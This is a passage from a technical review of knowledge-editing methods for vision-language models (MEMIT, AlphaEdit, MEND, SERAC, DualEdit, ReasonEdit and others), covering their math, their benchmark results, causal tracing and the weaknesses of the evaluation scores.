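An operator who corrects a fact about one violinist will probably have other facts to correct. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. The paper reports that MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier approaches. However, teaching the model that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple does not teach it the reverse, that Apple's chief executive is Tim Cook, so the operator must edit each direction separately.

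Let the columns of K₁ be the keys to edit and those of V₁ their new values, and let K₀ hold a sample of keys to preserve. MEMIT adds to W the matrix

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

ROME makes the edited matrix map the key to the new value exactly, whereas this formula balances the error on the new facts against the error on the old ones. In the two-dimensional case, with K₀K₀ᵀ as the identity matrix, the output for the key (1,0) moves only halfway to the new value, to (1,1.5).

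Such compromises add up over successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT separately by making a long series of single edits to the text-only model GPT-J. The model's recall of facts about similar subjects declined steadily with both methods. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but its individual edits also succeeded less often.

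*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the compromise between preserving old facts and fitting new ones. It confines the edit to the directions that the preserved keys, K₀, do not use, called their null space. If P is the matrix that projects onto these directions, then PK₀ = 0. Adding ΔP to W therefore changes none of the preserved values, because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the update can be optimized to fit the new facts.

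The worked example also shows that the projection may shift the disturbance from the keys on the list to other keys. Suppose the developer wants to protect the key (0.6,0.8), which ROME disturbed. The only direction orthogonal to this key is (0.8,−0.6). An edit along that direction that still turns (1,0) into (0,3) gives W' = [[0,1.5],[3,−1.25]]. (This leaves out a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep updates small.) The protected key keeps its value of (1.2,0.8), but the value of (0,1), which ROME left untouched, changes from (0,1) to (1.5,−1.25).

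A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so more room, but Fang and colleagues sample 100,000 facts to fill K₀, and those facts leave almost no direction completely unused. They therefore treat directions that the keys use very little, with eigenvalues below 0.01, as unused, which makes the protection approximate even for the sampled facts. After 2,000 successive edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits had taken hold, against 65.7% of MEMIT's. AlphaEdit also did much less damage to other knowledge, but the score for facts about similar subjects still fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9, compared with 51.6 for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model, since 98.6% of MEMIT's edits took hold in GPT-J.

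All of these figures come from text-only models. Because K₀ comes from Wikipedia text, it contains no keys produced when the model processes a photograph. A developer using AlphaEdit in a VLM would also have to sample pictures paired with questions, or the facts that the model recalls from images would not be protected.

### Learning how to edit

MEND trains a second network to make edits. When a model fine-tunes on one example, each token contributes a column times a row, δxᵀ, to the gradient for a weight matrix (the direction in which to move its weights), where x is the layer's input and δ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the editing network therefore needs only 8,192 input numbers per token. The network converts x and δ into a new pair whose product is the update.

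The editing network learns from a large set of practice edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for VLMs. Training rewards the network when the edited model gives the new answer to reworded questions and keeps its old answers to unrelated ones, both with and without pictures. Once the network is trained, each edit is quick. But the developer must train a new network for each model, and has little reason to trust it on edits unlike those in its training set.

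Cheng and colleagues ran the first comparison of editing methods on VLMs, and MEND performed best overall. It got 99.4% of the tokens in the new answers right when applied to the language part of BLIP-2, and 98.5% of the answers matched exactly. It reached only 65.2% when applied to the vision part, which here was the Q-Former, a network that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a change near the end of the language model acts directly on the answer, whereas a change to the vision part only alters what the language model receives.

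Later work has shown that editing the visual route can be reliable. VisEdit, an editor that changes the image tokens after they have entered the language model, reaches 97.3% on BLIP-2 in Shi and colleagues' tests. Later work has also shown that MEND's results depend heavily on the test. The 99.4% figure came from one early model and one set of mostly simple questions. In *ReasonEdit*, Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried MEND on questions that require reasoning about a picture, using errors that four VLMs had really made. It corrected between 25% and 62% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

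### Keeping the edit outside the weights

SERAC, from the same 2022 paper by Mitchell and colleagues that defined edit scope, adds three components to the original model. A memory stores the edits, a scope classifier compares each new question with them, and a small second model answers the questions that fall within the scope of an edit. The original model, whose weights never change, answers all other questions.

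Other memory-based methods include in-context editing (IKE), which places the new fact in the prompt after worked examples of how to apply such facts. GRACE keeps a codebook of the model's internal states at past errors. When a new input's state is close enough to an entry, GRACE replaces that state with a corrected one. WISE copies part of one layer, writes the edits into the copy, and routes each question through either the copy or the original.

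A memory-based editor protects unrelated answers only if its scope test works. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, SERAC gave nearly every new answer correctly and changed no answers to unrelated text questions. Yet its multimodal locality on BLIP-2 was 2.9%, meaning that almost every unrelated question about a picture got a different answer. In-context editing (IKE) scored 2.5%. SERAC's classifier had been built for text, and IKE as tested had no scope test, because the new fact was always in the prompt.

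### Scope tests that take account of the picture

DualEdit combines a change inside the language model with a gate. Shi and colleagues first added random noise to the text or image tokens at different layers of LLaVA and measured how much the output changed. The two kinds of token mattered most at different depths. They then tried edits at many layers and chose layer 16 for text tokens and layer 19 for image tokens. Both layers are in the language model, so the image encoder is unchanged. At each of these layers, an adapter (a small trained network) rewrites the tokens using a stored representation of the edit example.

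The gate controls whether the adapters run. It compares the model's internal state at the last token of the new question with its state at the last token of the edit example, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is below a threshold, the original model answers. Shi and colleagues found that the last token, by which point the model has combined the picture with the question, could separate questions inside the scope from those outside it, but averages over the image tokens or over the text tokens could not.

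The table gives their results for BLIP-2 on MMEdit's picture questions, in percent. Text locality is the share of unrelated text-only questions whose answers stay the same.

| Editor | Reliability | Text locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language part | 24.9 | 98.9 | 89.6 |
| MEND | 92.6 | 96.1 | 65.2 |
| In-context editing | 100.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| SERAC | 91.2 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
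| VisEdit | 97.3 | 100.0 | 84.9 |
| DualEdit | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

DualEdit's advantage comes mostly from the gate. Without it, reliability is the same but multimodal locality drops to 72.0%. With the gate, editing only the text tokens already gives 97.8% reliability and 99.9% multimodal locality, so the image adapter adds almost nothing on these questions. The adapter matters much more for captioning, where reliability is 82.6% when editing text tokens alone, 94.0% when editing image tokens alone, and 96.9% when editing both. A caption request contains few words that bear on the picture, which may be why editing the image tokens matters more.

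The unrelated questions in this test come with other pictures, which makes them fairly easy for the gate to exclude. A photograph of Torvander's whole orchestra is harder, because an edit about her instrument should not change the answer about the man beside her. Zeng and colleagues built FGVEdit, a benchmark for such cases, with 11,112 examples drawn from pictures that contain several things. Gu and colleagues report that on this benchmark VisEdit changed no answers to unrelated text questions, but scored only 47.8% for keeping its answers about other things in the picture used for the edit.

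Zeng and colleagues' own editor, MSCKE, keeps SERAC's design but replaces the scope classifier with one that reads both picture and text. The classifier encodes them with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and uses the words of the question to pick out the relevant parts of the image. It then compares the result with each stored edit. If the similarity is at least 0.5, the question goes to the second model. BLIP-2 takes 121 milliseconds per query, and the classifier adds 36 milliseconds. The classifier also works with a different VLM without retraining, because it uses its own encoders rather than the VLM's internal states.

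Their main measure, specificity, averages two scores for questions about the edited picture: how often the model gives the new answer where the edit implies one, and how often it keeps its old answer elsewhere. On BLIP-2, SERAC scores 31.9 and MSCKE 61.6. On MiniGPT-4, another early VLM, they score 37.9 and 57.2. An unedited model keeps all its old answers, so it scores at least 50. SERAC is therefore worse than no editing, and MSCKE is better by at most about 12 points on BLIP-2. MEND, with no scope test, scores 65.9 on BLIP-2 and 67.4 on MiniGPT-4. Putting MSCKE's classifier in front of MEND raises these to 68.4 and 72.0, the best results in the comparison. Including the picture in the scope test clearly helps, but how well the editor applies the new fact matters at least as much.

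Gu and colleagues address the same problem by training the comparison. Their gate also uses the last token, but first passes its state through a small network. Training moves an edit closer to questions that follow from it and further from questions that only look similar. For Torvander, "Which clef does she usually read?" should end up close to the edit and "What is the man beside her playing?" far from it, although the second question uses nearly the same words and the same photograph.

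ReasonEdit, Qiu and colleagues' editor, stores explanations along with answers. When the model makes an error, the user supplies the right answer and a few statements that lead to it, such as "the instrument is held under the chin". The editor then adds two kinds of entry to a codebook. The first kind uses the whole picture and question as its key and a sentence stating the answer as its value. The second pairs one statement with the patch of the picture that shows it. The user can crop this patch, or the VLM can find it by scoring candidate regions. For each new question, the editor looks up the five nearest keys and puts their sentences in the prompt. If even the nearest key is too far away, it adds nothing.

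The result then depends on which keys count as close. Qiu and colleagues found that keys from a vision layer are close when the picture is the same, even if the questions differ, while keys from a language layer are close when the questions are similar, even if the pictures differ. They therefore build each key by joining an embedding from one vision layer to an embedding of the question from a separate text encoder. To choose the layer and the relative weight of the two embeddings, they treat the keys as a network, with stronger links between closer keys, and measure how well its clusters match pictures, questions, and the two together.

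The researchers tested ReasonEdit on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, using two sets of questions. ReasonEdit corrected 96% to 100% of the errors. GRACE corrected 97% to 98%, but its corrections carried over less often to new situations. On the FVQA dataset, the researchers showed the models new pictures containing the same detail that had misled them. ReasonEdit answered 92% to 97% of these correctly and GRACE 54% to 60%. The explanations account for much of the difference. In a related test, the models answered 67% to 75% of such questions correctly when the codebook held only answers, and 78% to 82% when it held only explanations.

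However, ReasonEdit changes more answers that were already right than GRACE does. It preserved 85% to 95% of these answers, while GRACE preserved 86% to 99%. ReasonEdit also needs a person to write the explanations, although adding one irrelevant sentence for every two original ones barely affected the results. The tests were multiple-choice, which is easier for the models than composing an answer.

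### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME and many later editors choose a layer by causal tracing, which finds the internal states that carry a fact. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" as normal. In the second, they add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the prediction fails. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a single internal state from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried the information. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest effects, apart from those just before the answer, appeared in middle layers at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs. ROME therefore edits an MLP at that token.

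The method did not transfer directly to VLMs. Basu and colleagues found that adding noise to LLaVA's 576 image tokens damages the computation so badly that restoring a few states doesn't repair it, so they disrupt the question instead. For a picture of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model ignores the picture. Restoring states from the normal run then points to the MLPs in layers 1 to 4. In the same language model without vision, the corresponding layers are 4 to 7. MultEdit worked best at layer 2, which seems to confirm that the trace found the right place.

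Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already given a reason to doubt such confirmations. Previous work had mostly compared averages over many facts, so they checked individual ones. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited it with ROME at several layers. If facts are stored where tracing finds them, edits should work best there. In a statistical model of edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with stronger traces.

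Part of this result may reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editors, other measures of success and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. They attribute this to the way a model builds up an answer over many layers, which lets a strong enough change at one layer override what the others contribute. Tracing still helped to show which token to edit, though not which layer. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters and handled only text.

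Basu and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They report in an appendix that edits at middle and late layers of LLaVA also work fairly well, though less well than early ones, and they cite Hase and colleagues for the same pattern. They compared averages across layers and did not check whether the trace for a particular question predicts the best layer to edit for that question. Their experiment therefore supports using early layers by default in MultEdit, but it does not support tracing each fact before editing it.

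Other editors work best in other layers. Shi and colleagues' adapters did best at layers 16 and 19 of BLIP-2 and badly in the first two, where multimodal locality without the gate was about 30%. Gu and colleagues choose layers for each edit from the second half of the network, by measuring how much each MLP raises the probability of the new answer at the last token of the prompt. These choices don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different tokens. Basu and colleagues edit at the words "this woman", where the model retrieves information about the person. Gu and colleagues look at the end of the question, where the model assembles the answer. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues had found strong effects in middle layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token.

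Two text-only results from 2026 suggest that tracing is a rough guide at best. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with three different sentences and got layers 16, 12 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with how well edits worked across the layers of two models that write text by filling in blanks. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA, an almost perfect match, but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits there still worked well in layers where tracing found little. A developer who wants to correct Torvander's instrument can therefore use tracing to choose where to begin, but should try practice edits at several layers and measure the results, with the same editor and the same kind of picture question.

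Overriding the old answer is enough for a correction, but not for removing a fact such as Torvander's home town. If an edit at one layer can override a fact that other layers still carry, its success is no evidence that those layers have lost the fact.

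## Checking how far an edit reaches and what else it changes

Suppose a developer has edited the model so that it answers "the violin" when a user shows it one photograph of Torvander and asks what she plays. Most editors can do this. The developer still has to check whether the model gives the same answer when the photograph or wording changes, whether it can draw conclusions from the answer, and whether it now also says "the violin" for people who play something else.

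### The standard scores

Researchers judge edits by their reliability, generality, locality and portability. For VLMs, they usually split generality and locality into a text version and an image version. As before, f₀ is the old model and f* the edited one. An edit consists of a picture i, a question x and a chosen answer y*. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all test cases. The formulas below follow Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, a benchmark for editing VLMs.

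| Score | Formula | Test in Torvander's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | E 1[f*(i, x) = y*] | The photograph used for the edit, with "What does this woman play?", gives "the violin" |
| Text generality | E 1[f*(i, x′) = y*] | The same photograph, with "Which instrument is hers?", gives "the violin" |
| Image generality | E 1[f*(i′, x) = y*] | Another photograph of her, with the original question, gives "the violin" |
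| Text locality | E 1[f*(u) = f₀(u)] | "How many people live in Ystad?", with no picture, gives the same answer as before |
| Multimodal locality | E 1[f*(j, u) = f₀(j, u)] | A photograph of a trumpeter, with "What does this man play?", gives the same answer as before |
| Portability | E 1[f*(i, q) = a] | The first photograph, with "Which clef does she usually read?", gives "the treble clef" |

Locality tests count an unchanged answer as a success even if that answer was wrong. Portability questions also require facts outside the edit, such as that violinists read the treble clef. A model that lacks such a fact will probably fail the question however well the edit worked.

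### Whether the model can use the new fact

VLKEB contains 8,174 edits. Huang and colleagues set aside 3,174 for testing and use the rest for editors that require training, such as MEND. Each edit is meant to make the model identify the subject of a picture as something else of the same kind, for instance Fort Smith instead of the Texan city of Wichita Falls. MMEdit, the earlier benchmark, tested image generality with pictures generated from captions, which did not always match the originals. VLKEB uses a second real photograph of the same thing. Its locality pictures also resemble the edited ones, which makes it harder for an editor to keep the model's answers about them unchanged.

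Huang and colleagues test portability with questions that follow links in a database of facts. For example, after an edit makes the model identify a man in a picture as the actor Andre Braugher, a one-hop question is about where the person in the picture was born (Chicago). A three-hop question is about the time zone of the city where he studied. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent, with one-hop questions for portability.

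| Editor | Reliability | Image generality | Multimodal locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, late language layer | 99.6 | 99.3 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.8 | 97.6 | 18.8 | 54.4 |
| MEND | 99.5 | 99.5 | 90.1 | 40.4 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.9 | 45.0 |
| In-context editing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 63.3 |

These editors differ little in reliability and image generality. MEND protects unrelated answers best, but its portability equals that of the unedited model, so the edits did not measurably improve what LLaVA could infer. Fine-tuning the language layer made inference worse. Fine-tuning the projector improved it, possibly because this changes who the language model identifies in the picture and leaves its knowledge of that person usable. But the advantage is not consistent, since fine-tuning the vision part of Qwen-VL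 left portability slightly below that of the unedited model.

In-context editing has the highest portability here. On four-hop questions it drops to 53.7%, while the unedited LLaVA drops to 36.3%.

Some of the failures may come from missing knowledge. When Huang and colleagues also taught the model the connecting fact, that Braugher was born in Chicago, portability with MEND rose from 40.4% to 70.7%. Portability with SERAC rose from 45.0% to 72.8%, but its memory retrieved the added fact because the wording resembled the test question. The model therefore received the answer without using the edit about who was in the picture.

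### Whether pictures and names lead to the same answer

MC-MKE, the benchmark that separates misrecognition from misreading, rules out missing knowledge more carefully. Zhang and colleagues kept only facts that their models already got right, both from text and from a picture. They made 2,884 test edits of three kinds: 920 changed whom or what the model recognises in a picture, 982 changed a fact in a typed question, and 982 changed the answer to a question about a picture. After each edit they measured consistency, the share of cases in which the model also answers correctly by the route the edit did not use.

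Suppose the model had mistaken Torvander for a cellist in her orchestra, and the developer edits it to identify the person in the photograph as "Elna Torvander". If the model already knows that Torvander plays the violin, it should now answer "the violin" when asked about the photograph, without being trained on that answer. In tests of this kind, fine-tuning the last language layer of InstructBLIP reached 98.5% reliability, which measures whether the model learned the new name, but only 9.1% consistency, which measures whether it connected the name with what it knew about the person. Fine-tuning the part that links the image encoder to the language model lowered reliability to 89.6% but raised consistency to 38.1%. This supports repairing recognition errors on the visual side, although more than half of the inferences still failed.

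Edits to typed facts scored much higher on consistency, at 90.4% with the same fine-tuned language layer, but the right answer about the picture in that test is the answer the edit inserted. A model can therefore score well by repeating that answer indiscriminately. Locality was only 4.0%, which suggests that this is roughly what happened. Repetition doesn't work for recognition edits, because their follow-up questions have a different answer from the edit. Adding a scope test does not make the model answer those questions correctly either. SERAC, which here used the fine-tuned model for questions within the scope of an edit, raised the locality of recognition edits from almost zero to 87.7% but left their consistency at 9.1%.

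### Whether a text edit changes the pictures a model draws

Unlike the VLMs discussed so far, unified multimodal models generate images as well as text. An edit could therefore change such a model's written answers but not its images. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, test this with UNIKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits. In their example, an edit makes the model write that an apple is blue. They then prompt it for a picture of an apple without mentioning the colour, and use a large VLM to check whether the picture shows the edited fact.

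Gao and colleagues applied MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a related editor, PMET, to three unified models. In the best case, edits to relations such as a person's occupation succeeded 92% of the time in text, but only 13% of the corresponding pictures showed the new fact. The highest overall success rate for pictures was 18.5%, from a combination of model and editor that succeeded 76.3% of the time in text.

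The rate improved for all nine combinations of model and editor when the edited model first wrote a short passage recalling facts about the subject. The image generator received this passage along with the original request, so the tester did not have to supply the answer. With PMET, Ovis-U1 had the largest gain, from 9.7% to 28.3%, but BLIP3o-4B rose only from 18.5% to 19.3%. Even in Ovis-U1, the passage contained the new answer only 53.6% of the time, so many edits were lost before image generation began and many more were lost during it.

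Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the signal that passes from the language model to the image generator. In Ovis-U1, a fixed projection shrinks this signal, and the edit barely changes the result. Its cosine distance from the unedited model's signal is 0.018 with the edit and 0.154 with the written passage. In BLIP3o-4B, the distance is 0.031 with the edit and only grows to 0.064 with the passage. The explanation is plausible, but any added text would move the signal somewhat, so the distances alone do not show that the generator received the edited fact.

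### Which edits fail most

VLKEB and MC-MKE describe knowledge as links between named things. Much of what people want a model to learn from pictures is less tidy, such as the meaning of a referee's gesture. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, therefore pair images with short descriptions in ordinary prose. The benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images, divided into three types:

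- Visual entities (1,591 items) are people and things such as the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović. An edit swaps in a picture of another player and changes details such as his club.
- Visual semantics (507 items) are gestures, actions, relations between objects and similar matters. One edit exchanges the assistant referee's signal for offside with the signal for a substitution, and moves the restart of play to the penalty spot.
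- User-specific knowledge (842 items) links a person to their own things, such as a pet or a toy. The model has no old answer to replace, so the edit adds a fact.

Du and colleagues conclude that visual semantics and user-specific knowledge are the hardest to edit. Their results support this most clearly for portability. In LLaVA-1.5, in-context editing reached 51.3% portability on entities, 26.1% on visual semantics and 22.9% on user-specific knowledge. Its reliability on picture questions was similar for all three, at 60.0%, 61.9% and 62.7%. In BLIP-2, user-specific edits were also less reliable, at 31.0% against about 42% for the others.

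The portability gap partly reflects differences between the tests. For entities, the question adds a fact, for example by asking when the designer of the Eiffel Tower was born. For the other two types, Du and colleagues put two pictures side by side and ask a question such as what colour top the referee signalling offside is wearing. The model must use the edit to find the right figure and read a detail from it. This is a sensible test of visual knowledge, but it may be harder for any type of knowledge.

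SERAC's scores on this benchmark show that locality can be misleading on its own. SERAC kept about 99% of LLaVA's answers to unrelated picture questions, after keeping almost none in VLKEB. It seems to have preserved these answers by hardly ever using its edits, although Du and colleagues suggest that its retrieval was accurate. Fine-tuning only the module between the image encoder and the language model cannot affect a question without a picture, so that method's text reliability score is the same as the unedited model's. On entity edits in LLaVA, both that method and SERAC score 35.7%, and their scores are within 0.2 points of each other in eight of the nine combinations of model and edit type.

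UNIKE reports that edits to size and occupation showed up best in generated images, since a generator can draw an object next to something of known size or put a person in uniform. Shape and authorship were among the hardest to show, authorship because a picture of a novel gives few visible clues to who wrote it.

### Training an edit on groups of equivalent inputs

Training an edit on a group of inputs that should all have the same answer can make the edit more general. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) calls such a group a knowledge unit. Torvander's unit pairs every photograph of her with every wording of the question about her instrument. An edit is robust if the model gives the new answer for every pair in the unit and keeps its old predictions outside the unit.

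Nobody can collect the whole unit, so the paper's method, ASAM (adversarial subspace alignment), generates variants inside the model. It works in three steps:

1. Join the embeddings of the picture and the question into one vector, z. Calculate which small change δ, no larger than a limit ε, would make the new answer less likely. Starting from several random points, take one step in that direction to obtain variants z + δ. These are inputs close to the original on which the edit is weakest.
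2. Run the original and the variants through the layer that is being edited, and scale each resulting state to length 1.
3. Change the layer so that all these states point the same way. The original's state stays fixed as an anchor, and the training signal acts on the variants.

To measure agreement in the third step, the method stacks the states as rows of a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which show how strongly the rows extend along different directions. The loss is

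L = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) ),

where τ controls how sharply the loss penalises disagreement. With two identical states, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and for τ = 1 the loss is 0.22. With two states at right angles, both values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Training adds this loss to the usual ones for reliability and locality. (Two exactly opposite states would also give 1.41 and 0, so the paper is wrong to treat a single direction as proof that the states are identical. Small changes to an input are unlikely to reverse a state, however.)

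ASAM can be added to existing editors. For BLIP-2 with WISE, it raised generality on MMEdit's picture questions from 84.8% to 94.0%, and on captions from 82.5% to 86.2%. Other gains were smaller. With MEND, generality was already 94.2% and rose to 94.7%. LLaVA and Qwen2-VL had much more room to improve, but generality rose only from 64.0% to 64.7% in LLaVA and from 68.8% to 70.0% in Qwen2-VL. The adversarial variants account for only part of the rise to 94.0%, because a version of ASAM that used only the original examples reached 92.0%. Adding ordinary paraphrases to that version did not improve it.

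A knowledge unit is narrower than an edit's scope because all its members share one answer. It leaves out the question about Torvander's clef and the question "Is she a cellist?", whose answer should change from yes to no. *Beyond Binary Edits* measures generality within the unit but not portability.

### When the edited model stops looking

An edit that applies to many wordings of a question may also apply to the wrong pictures. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that makes a model say a boy in a photograph is wearing black shoes. The edited model still answers "black" when it is shown a boy in yellow shoes and asked a similar question, and also when it is given no picture. Han and colleagues use the term "transient blindness" for this tendency to rely on the words and neglect the image when a question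 resembles the edit.

Ordinary locality tests rarely catch this, because their questions have little in common with the edit. Han and colleagues' evaluation, De-VQA, recombines questions and pictures. It takes the edited question and picture, finds a similar question with a picture of its own, and adds an unrelated pair. From these it builds seven tests in three groups:

- Random image: the edited question with the unrelated picture, and the unrelated question with the edited picture.
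- No image: the edited question and the similar question, each without a picture.
- Consistent image: the edited question with the similar question's picture, the similar question with the edited picture, and the similar question with its own picture.

Each test's score is the share of cases in which the model does *not* repeat the edited answer. In Torvander's case, the model fails if it sees a trumpeter and answers "the violin".

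Many editors with nearly perfect scores on the older tests did badly. SERAC and two lifelong editors, LEMoE and LiveEdit, scored below 0.3 without an image, below 0.1 with a random image and below 0.2 with consistent images. Fine-tuning the vision part scored perfectly without an image, but only because a text-only question never passes through the part that changed.

To find the cause, Han and colleagues worked backwards from the final internal state, layer by layer, and recorded which tokens contributed most to it. In the upper layers of the original models, image tokens contributed more than text tokens. After an edit with MEND, the image tokens' share fell sharply. This tracing method seems to identify tokens that matter, since the models kept at least 87% of their performance when Han and colleagues masked all other tokens in the top four layers.

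Their remedy adds a term to MEND's training that penalises any change an edit makes to the model's output on three kinds of input: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question with no picture, and a similar question with its own picture. The scores rose to about 0.7 for questions with no picture or their own picture, and 0.6 for those with an unrelated picture. Across models and datasets, locality improved by 17% on average, and the edits remained accurate.

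These three kinds of input are also among the seven tests, so some of the improvement is on the type of material used in training. Performance remained limited on the similar question with the edited picture, which was not part of the training. That test is also debatable, because if the similar question is close to a rewording of the original, the edited answer is correct and an editor with good text generality loses points for giving it. More broadly, the scores only measure whether the model avoids one answer, so a model that called the trumpet a piano would pass.

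### What happens after many edits

All the results so far, apart from UNIKE's, come from making one edit, testing it and restoring the model. An operator who corrects facts as reports come in needs the edits to accumulate. Huang and colleagues simulated this by testing each edit again after later ones. When they fine-tuned a late language layer of LLaVA-1.5, reliability fell from 99.9% immediately after an edit to 88.6% after ten more edits and 72.3% after a hundred. BLIP-2's reliability fell to 57.5% after ten and 47.2% after a hundred.

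SERAC keeps its edits but retrieves them less accurately as they accumulate. In LLaVA, its reliability stayed at 98.6% after a hundred edits, but text generality fell from 97.5% to 70.3% because reworded questions increasingly retrieved the wrong entry. With MEND, the models stopped producing valid numbers after about 14 edits in MiniGPT-4, 20 in LLaVA and 50 in BLIP-2. MEND's editing network had learned to change the original weights, and after several edits it was working on weights unlike any in its training.

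Newer editors hold up better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, compared nine of them over a stream of edits, including their own, ScopeEdit, which lets an edit spread between text and images only if the two support each other. Two of the others were built for long sequences in VLMs: LiveEdit adds a small module for every edit, and M-ORE writes all edits into a fixed, limited part of the weights. These are the scores for LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits on MMEdit's picture questions, in percent:

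| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language part | 74.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 84.2 | 65.7 |
| MEND | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 75.3 | 61.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.3 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 88.5 | 77.7 |
| SERAC | 87.7 | 85.0 | 67.1 | 92.3 | 20.8 |
| LiveEdit | 90.2 | 91.4 | 81.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| M-ORE | 93.5 | 90.2 | 80.8 | 96.1 | 90.0 |
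| ScopeEdit | 92.5 | 96.1 | 84.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 |

AlphaEdit's performance barely declined over the sequence of edits, but its reliability was only 72.6% after the first edit, far below its results in text-only models. Li and colleagues included picture questions among the facts AlphaEdit was meant to preserve, so the gap does not come from using the usual text-only sample.

Li and colleagues define locality differently from VLKEB, so the two sets of numbers are hard to compare. They compute it as exp(−KL), where KL measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved. A small shift with KL = 0.1 gives a score of about 90%, even if the most likely answer stays the same. Their formula also compares the model with its state just before the latest edit, so the score could stay high after every edit while the model slowly drifts over a hundred edits.

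ASAM has been less successful over long sequences of edits than its single-edit results suggest. After 100 edits to BLIP-2 with WISE, adding ASAM raised generality from 34.9% to 50.9%. Locality was maintained only for text, although *Beyond Binary Edits* describes it as maintained. Multimodal locality fell from 7.3% to 3.4%, meaning that almost every unrelated answer about a picture changed.

### Do the scores predict use in practice?

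Part of the answer is that MMKE-Bench, like several earlier benchmarks, grades by counting correct tokens. The tester usually gives the model the question and the target answer together, then checks at each position whether the model's prediction matches the next token of the target. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct preceding ones, even if it would have begun the answer differently. For example, one of VLKEB's answers is "Eastern Time Zone". A model that would have answered "Pacific" misses the first word, but given "Eastern" it can easily predict "Time" and "Zone". If each word is one token, it scores two thirds for a wrong answer.

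This helps explain why unedited models averaged 36.8% on VLKEB's portability questions, and why the unedited LLaVA scored 35.7% on MMKE-Bench's invented details about entities. A token score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. For instance, in-context editing's 63.3% portability in LLaVA is a gain of 23 points over the unedited model.

UNIKE's text score is more lenient still, because it checks only the first token. If the target is "the violin", a model about to write "the cello" passes. The score also depends heavily on wording. For edits to attributes such as colour, text success fell by roughly 70% of its value when Gao and colleagues moved the object from the wording of the edit into a realistic scene. MC-MKE requires the complete answer to match, but accepts an average of about 18 forms of each answer so that correct synonyms are not marked wrong.

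Some tests also give the editing method information it would not have in use. In-context editing is tested with the relevant fact already in the prompt, but in use a system would first have to work out which edit the user's question concerns. Huang and colleagues left in-context editing out of their sequential tests for this reason.

VLKEB, MC-MKE and two of MMKE-Bench's three types of edit replace the model's knowledge with falsehoods, because researchers can produce falsehoods in quantity and be sure the model did not already believe them. Torvander, by contrast, wants a falsehood replaced with the truth. The model's other knowledge about her may support the correction, which would make it easier than a benchmark edit. But real errors tend to concern things a model knows poorly, which may make them harder to correct. MEND did far worse on the real errors in Qiu and colleagues' tests than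 on VLKEB's invented facts.

Averages can also hide edits that succeed in one respect but fail in another. Li and colleagues examined edits that M-ORE had made in LLaVA and kept only those that worked on their own example. They then required a score of at least 80% for generality (carrying over to equivalent inputs) and 95% for locality (leaving unrelated inputs unaffected). Of the edits they kept, 62.2% met both requirements. The rest, which a check of the original question alone would have approved, failed on generality only (28.6%), locality only (7.2%) or both (2.0%).

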